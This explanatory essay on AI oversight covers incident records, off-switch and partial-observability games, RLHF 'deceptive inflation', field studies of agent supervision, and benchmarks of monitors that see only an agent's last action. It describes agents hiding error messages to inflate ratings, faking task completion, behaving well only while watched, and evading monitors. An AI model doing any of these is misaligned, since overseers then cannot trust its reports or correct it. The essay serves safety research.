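Incident records depend on what companies notice and report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that came from public documents, 21 were in Anthropic's reports on its own models, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But a case where an agent had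 erased the evidence would be much less likely to reach the list. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

METR has since asked companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). To help estimate risk, the records should also include alerts that staff dismissed and tests in which nothing went wrong. Without them, nobody can calculate how often a dismissed alert turns out to matter.

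## Supervisors who see less than the machine they oversee

The OpenAI staff who let a test continue in June 2026 had less information about it than the agents they were supervising. Researchers have studied this kind of supervision in mathematical models, where a person can stop a machine but doesn't know everything the machine has observed. The true risk here is the probability of harm given everything either of them has observed.

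### A robot that finds a failing shelf

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to pull an item off a top shelf at high speed. Its cameras and force sensors have detected that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The supervisor on the floor has no way of seeing this. She knows only that 30 per cent of such proposals are hazardous, and how much she values each outcome:

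| Outcome | Value to her | Chance if the bracket is sound | Chance if it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples into the aisle | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| Item drops | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 15% | 0% |
| Faster pick, no incident | +500 | 80% | 0% |
| Average value | | +430 | −840 |

She expects the retrieval to yield 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Stopping the robot yields 0, so she would let it go ahead. The robot can request a review, which lowers the payoff by 100, but she would still trust it if it did. So it doesn't request one, and the stack probably comes down.

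The supervisor's estimate is calibrated, like that of the motorcyclist who knows both rates but can't see into the blind spot. The supervisor still loses a lot by not having the robot's information.

If $q$ is the probability that a proposal is hazardous, she should stop the robot when

$$430(1-q) - 840q < 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{430}{1270} \approx 0.34$$

Her estimate of 30 per cent is just below this. Now suppose the robot requests a review only when it has found a hazard, and she knows this. A request then raises her estimate to 100 per cent, so she expects −840 from continuing and stops the retrieval. Over 100 proposals, she gains 430 on each of the 70 safe ones and loses 100 on each of the 30 requests, for an average of +271 per proposal instead of +49.

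Tong also makes the robot unsure whether the supervisor would mind a toppled stack, since some supervisors might not. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would mind, multiplied by 840, exceeds the penalty of 100 for asking, so the chance has to be above 12 per cent. The share of hazardous proposals determines how often the robot asks but doesn't affect this threshold, so a request means the same thing whether hazards are common or rare.

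That holds only if the robot doesn't ask too often. Suppose 5 per cent of proposals are hazardous and the robot requests a review of every hazardous one. If it also requests reviews of more than 10 per cent of the safe ones, fewer than 34 per cent of its requests will concern a real hazard, and she should go back to ignoring them.

A supervisor who ignores requests may still learn from accidents. In Tong's example she learns immediately, because a failing bracket makes the robot topple or drop something nine times in ten. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a failing bracket as with a sound one, so seeing one raises her estimate to 46 per cent, above the threshold. When outcomes are less revealing, the robot can do better by asking anyway, since she will ignore the first request but take it into account from the next round. Tong does not settle how best to combine requests and outcomes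 to inform her, or what happens if damage from one round carries over into the next.

The example also relies on Tong's robot being able to act or ask but not withdraw its own proposal, a restriction that a real warehouse need not have. Without it, a robot that had found a broken bracket could leave the item on the shelf, and would need the supervisor only if it was uncertain whether she would want that.

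### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a situation in which a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone. In their *off-switch game*, the machine can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The machine's goal is to get what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is, and the person knows exactly how good or bad the action would be.

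Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the person values the action at +10 and a 40 per cent chance that they value it at −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if $u$ is the value of the action,

$$E[\max(u,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[u],0)$$

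The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the machine can do alone. They are equal only if the machine already knows whether the action is good or bad. A machine that shares the person's goals therefore gains by deferring whenever it is unsure what the person would decide.

This result depends on the person knowing everything relevant, but the warehouse supervisor didn't know about the bracket. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) works out what changes when each side has only part of the information.

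### Deleting files with half the facts each

In their main example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has obtained some code and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. Neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

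| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, a person with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. A person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = +2 and agrees. Only the version 2.0 cases are run, so the average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits when the code is modern. The person makes the same decisions as before, but the assistant also collects the +3 in the top left corner. The average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues found that no other pair of policies does as well.

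Always waiting for permission is worse than acting on legacy code without it, because people with version 1.0 overestimate its risk. They refuse because they put the chance of a crash at 50 per cent, when it is zero. An assistant that always waits can't correct this, since its requests look the same for legacy and modern code. If it acts on legacy code without permission, the person can infer that any request concerns modern code. The assistant then risks only a small harm (−1) with legacy code and leaves the person to prevent the larger one (−5).

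If the two could talk, the assistant would only have to say "legacy" or "modern". They would then run the code only when it matched, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

### Who can decide alone

The central result of Garber and colleagues concerns *redundant* observations, which add nothing about the situation to what the other party has already observed. There is a best joint policy in which the machine always waits for the person if the machine's observations are redundant, and one in which it never waits if the person's are. This holds even when the better-informed party doesn't know everything. For example, a doctor who has seen every test result that a diagnostic program used, and has also examined the patient, can decide without the program even if neither knows what is wrong.

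The 2017 off-switch game is a special case in which the machine has no information that the person lacks. The result also covers communication, because if one party can report everything it has observed, the other can decide alone. In the file-deletion example, the average would be 2 whichever party did the reporting.

In the warehouse, the robot has inspected the shelf, but only the supervisor knows how bad a toppled stack would be. Neither can safely take over the decision without the other's information.

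### Telling the person more can mean asking them less

Between those extremes, one might expect a machine to defer more often as the person learns more. Garber and colleagues show that this can be wrong, using a variant with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

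If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the assistant always to wait. The person refuses if the digit is 1 and agrees if it is 2, for an average of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If the person can now see the full version number and the assistant still always waits, the person refuses only on version 1.0, and the average rises to 7/6. The assistant can do better by running type A code without asking and waiting only with type B. The person then knows that a request means type B, and refuses on version 1.0 but agrees otherwise. Together they run everything except the case worth −5, for an average of 8/6.

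The person's extra information makes it possible to avoid just the one bad crash, but only if every request is about type B, so the assistant has to stop asking about type A. In other examples, the machine defers less after it loses information or gains a way to send messages.

More information never lowers the average payoff if both parties play the best joint policy. But that policy is hard to compute in large problems, and it requires people to work out what a request implies. Garber and colleagues also model a person who ignores that implication, as the warehouse supervisor did and as the Tupolev's crew did when TCAS told them to climb. Giving such a person more information can make the result worse, so a machine that shares the person's goals could have an incentive to show them less. It would be hard to tell that machine from one that hides information for its own reasons.

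### If people make mistakes, questions cost something or goals differ

These models assume that the person is rational, that asking is free, that there is only one round and that both parties want the same thing. None of this is reliably true, and it is possible to see roughly how much each assumption matters by changing the earlier example. Let $p$ be the machine's confidence that the action is worth +10 and not −10, with $p$ at least one half. Let $e$ be the chance that the person decides wrongly, and $c$ the cost of asking. The machine's gain from waiting is then

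$$10\,(1-p-e) - c$$

If asking carries no penalty, the machine should defer only when the person's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. At 60 per cent confidence, it should defer to a person who is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time, but at 95 per cent confidence the person must be wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. Most of the bail judges who overruled a risk score would probably have failed this test. At 95 per cent confidence, even a perfect person isn't worth asking if the penalty for asking is more than 0.5.

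Repeated rounds weaken human control. As the machine learns what people want, it becomes more confident, so $p$ rises towards 1 and the gain from waiting disappears. Its incentive to defer lasts only as long as its uncertainty. Losing that incentive is fine if the machine has learned correctly, but a machine that is confidently wrong has equally little reason to wait.

The assumption of shared goals matters most. In the file-deletion example, letting the assistant run legacy code without asking gains the person 3/4 per decision if it shares their goals. Suppose they would lose 100 per decision if it had goals of its own. Letting it run the code without asking is then worthwhile only if they are more than 99.3 per cent sure that it shares their goals (100 divided by 100.75). A long record of good behaviour may not justify that much confidence, because a model that can detect a test may behave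 well only while people are watching.

Garber and colleagues give a less dramatic reason for caution. The payoff in their model is the closest description of what the person acts to maximise, and it may leave out things the person cares about. A policy that maximises this payoff can therefore be bad for the person, even if the machine has no hostile aim. They recommend that designers weigh the payoff against keeping the machine willing to defer. This seems right to me only in the sense that the paper gives no formula for weighing the two.

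The case for preserving human authority is therefore that the loss from doing so is usually small and known, while the loss from trusting the wrong machine may be large and hard to detect beforehand. Always requiring approval loses 3/4 per decision in the example. It also protects the person only if they can recognise a bad request, because a machine with other goals could control what they see. A person needs less information to stop a machine than to approve its work, provided that stopping is harmless. It is harmless for a robot that leaves an item on a shelf, but may not be for a car in traffic.

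### Ratings of work that people only partly see

People also supervise language models by rating their work. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and further training makes the model produce answers that the program scores highly. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what this training produces when raters see only part of what the model did.

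In their example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried or whether it failed and hid the error. With invented values, and a rater who thinks that 25 per cent of empty logs conceal a failure, the comparison looks like this:

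| | Errors shown | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds (half the time) | +10 | +10 |
| Installation fails (half the time) | −6 | −8, since the user must find the fault |
| True average | +2 | +1 |
| Rater's view of a failure | −6 | 0.25 × −8 + 0.75 × 0 = −2 |
| Average according to the rater | +2 | +4 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors, although this makes its work worse. If the assistant always tries to install the software, every empty log conceals a failure, and the rater's estimated risk of failure is 75 percentage points too low. Training stops rewarding hidden errors only if the rater thinks that more than 75 per cent of empty logs conceal a failure.

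Lang and colleagues call this distortion *deceptive inflation*. The trained behaviour looks better to raters than the best possible behaviour does, and it makes them overestimate the work by more. The definition is based on these effects and doesn't require an intention to deceive.

Raters can also be too suspicious. Suppose an installation always succeeds and is worth 10, but the normal log is empty after a success. The assistant can produce a detailed log that proves it did the work, but reading the log lowers the value to the user by 2. A rater who thinks an empty log means success only 70 per cent of the time scores the quiet version at 7 and the detailed version at 8. Training then favours the detailed log, and the user loses 2. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which a model does worse work to keep raters from underestimating it.

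A policy trained on raters' judgments provably shows at least one of these two distortions when three conditions hold: what the raters see is fully determined by what happened, the trained policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the raters.

A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly would not be misled. They would know that every empty log hides a failure and would score hidden errors at +1. The law of total probability applies here again, and a misled rater's error comes from wrong beliefs about what an empty log means.

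Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. Training with this correction found the best policy in three of four small simulated tests, while standard training found it in none, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. The correction needs an accurate account of the raters' beliefs, and sometimes even that isn't enough. For example, a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so more ratings can't reveal which the user prefers.

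The proofs assume that raters calculate expected values and are more likely to choose a piece of work the better it looks compared with the alternative. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the proofs.

### What people need in order to oversee an agent

Passi and Singh (2026) studied how people supervise agents in practice in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. Their fieldwork included a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines their results, logs and failures afterward, rather than watching them continuously.

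Some agents appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data or a flawed reference. As with the empty log, the failure wasn't visible from the result alone. An agent decides how to pursue a goal and also carries out the steps, so a supervisor has to check its decisions as well as whether each step ran without error.

Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor needs to know enough about what the agent can do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and have time to intervene. Companies often supply only the means of intervening, such as a pause button or a request for approval. A pause button is of little use to a supervisor who can't tell when to press it. Reviewing every action would solve this but would also remove most of the benefit of having an agent.

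The report also warns that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people relax when it rarely fails. The supervisor may then take the blame for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing. The report recommends that companies give supervisors time, training and authority, and that agent developers make it easier to trace a result to the work that produced it.

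This is evidence of how oversight fails, but not of how often. The laboratory scientists were also looking for failures, so an ordinary user busy with other work would probably notice fewer.

### The last action and the steps before it

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a checker misses if it sees only an agent's last action. It pairs each of 100 office workflows that end in a violation of company rules with a harmless version that ends in the same action. In one pair, the agent submits a form to a marketing partner. The form contains identifiable customers' purchase histories in one version and only overall statistics in the other.

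A language model given only the last action detected 9 per cent of the violations (95 per cent interval 5 to 16). When it was also given the earlier steps, relevant company records, and instructions to work out the facts that mattered before judging the action, it detected 96 per cent (90 to 98). It wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the matching harmless cases.

A checker that read all the earlier steps without first working out the relevant facts did not close the gap, and a set of rules applied to those steps still let 92 per cent of the violations through. So although a supervisor with a complete log has, in principle, everything the agent observed, they can decide alone only if they can work out what the log means.

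Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the 9 per cent figure is low partly because they chose workflows in which the last action looks harmless. In 24 other cases where the action itself revealed the violation, both methods detected every violation. The 96 per cent figure may be too high, since language models could share a bias that the checks didn't expose, although the method agreed well with two people who labelled a sample without seeing its verdicts.

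One audit covered four weeks of work by a real company's marketing agent. The violation rate was 8 per cent when judged by outcomes, but reconstructing the earlier steps put the remaining risk at 61 per cent. Part of the difference came from near misses, such as a draft that contained restricted information but had not yet been sent.

Half the workflows in the main comparison were violations, but in most offices the share would be far lower. If 1 action in 100 breaks a rule, a checker with the same error rates will raise about seven alerts per 100 actions, and only 14 per cent of them will be correct. The warehouse supervisor, who should stop the robot only when the risk is above 34 per cent, would be right to ignore such an alert unless she could investigate it with little effort.

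### Putting a number on unobserved risk

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose that a control program should estimate the risk it can't see and include it in every decision. It would allow an action only if

$$S \ge B + \varepsilon$$

where $S$ scores the agent's ability to act correctly, judging by the available evidence, $B$ is an estimated upper bound on unobserved risk, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. The bound has three parts: how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from its usual pattern, whether decisions treat some groups of people differently, and whether actions that look harmless separately form a dangerous sequence.

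Their example of a sequence is five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, which may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. Suppose $S$ is 0.8 and the margin is 0.1. If the first transfer has a bound of 0.25, the total is 0.35 and the program allows it. If the repetition raises the bound to 0.75 by the fifth transfer, the total is 0.85 and the program blocks it.

Marín and Chaudhary describe the rule as a design principle, not a theorem. They conjecture that its three parts cover the known kinds of failure, and say the rule might need more terms for an agent that had learned the wrong goal or was deceiving its developers. They have built the program and traced how it would handle two attacks, but have not yet measured its performance.

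The penalties used to adjust the program's thresholds seem to conflict with their aim of overestimating unobserved risk when in doubt. The penalty is 2 for a false alarm and only 1 for a missed problem. If correct decisions score equally, those penalties favour blocking an action only when the chance of a problem is above two-thirds. In the warehouse, a missed hazard cost 840 and an unnecessary stop 430, so the supervisor had reason to act once the chance of a hazard was above about one-third.

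The estimate of drift is also limited because it compares an agent with its own earlier behaviour. An agent that had been unsafe from the start and stayed the same would show no drift.
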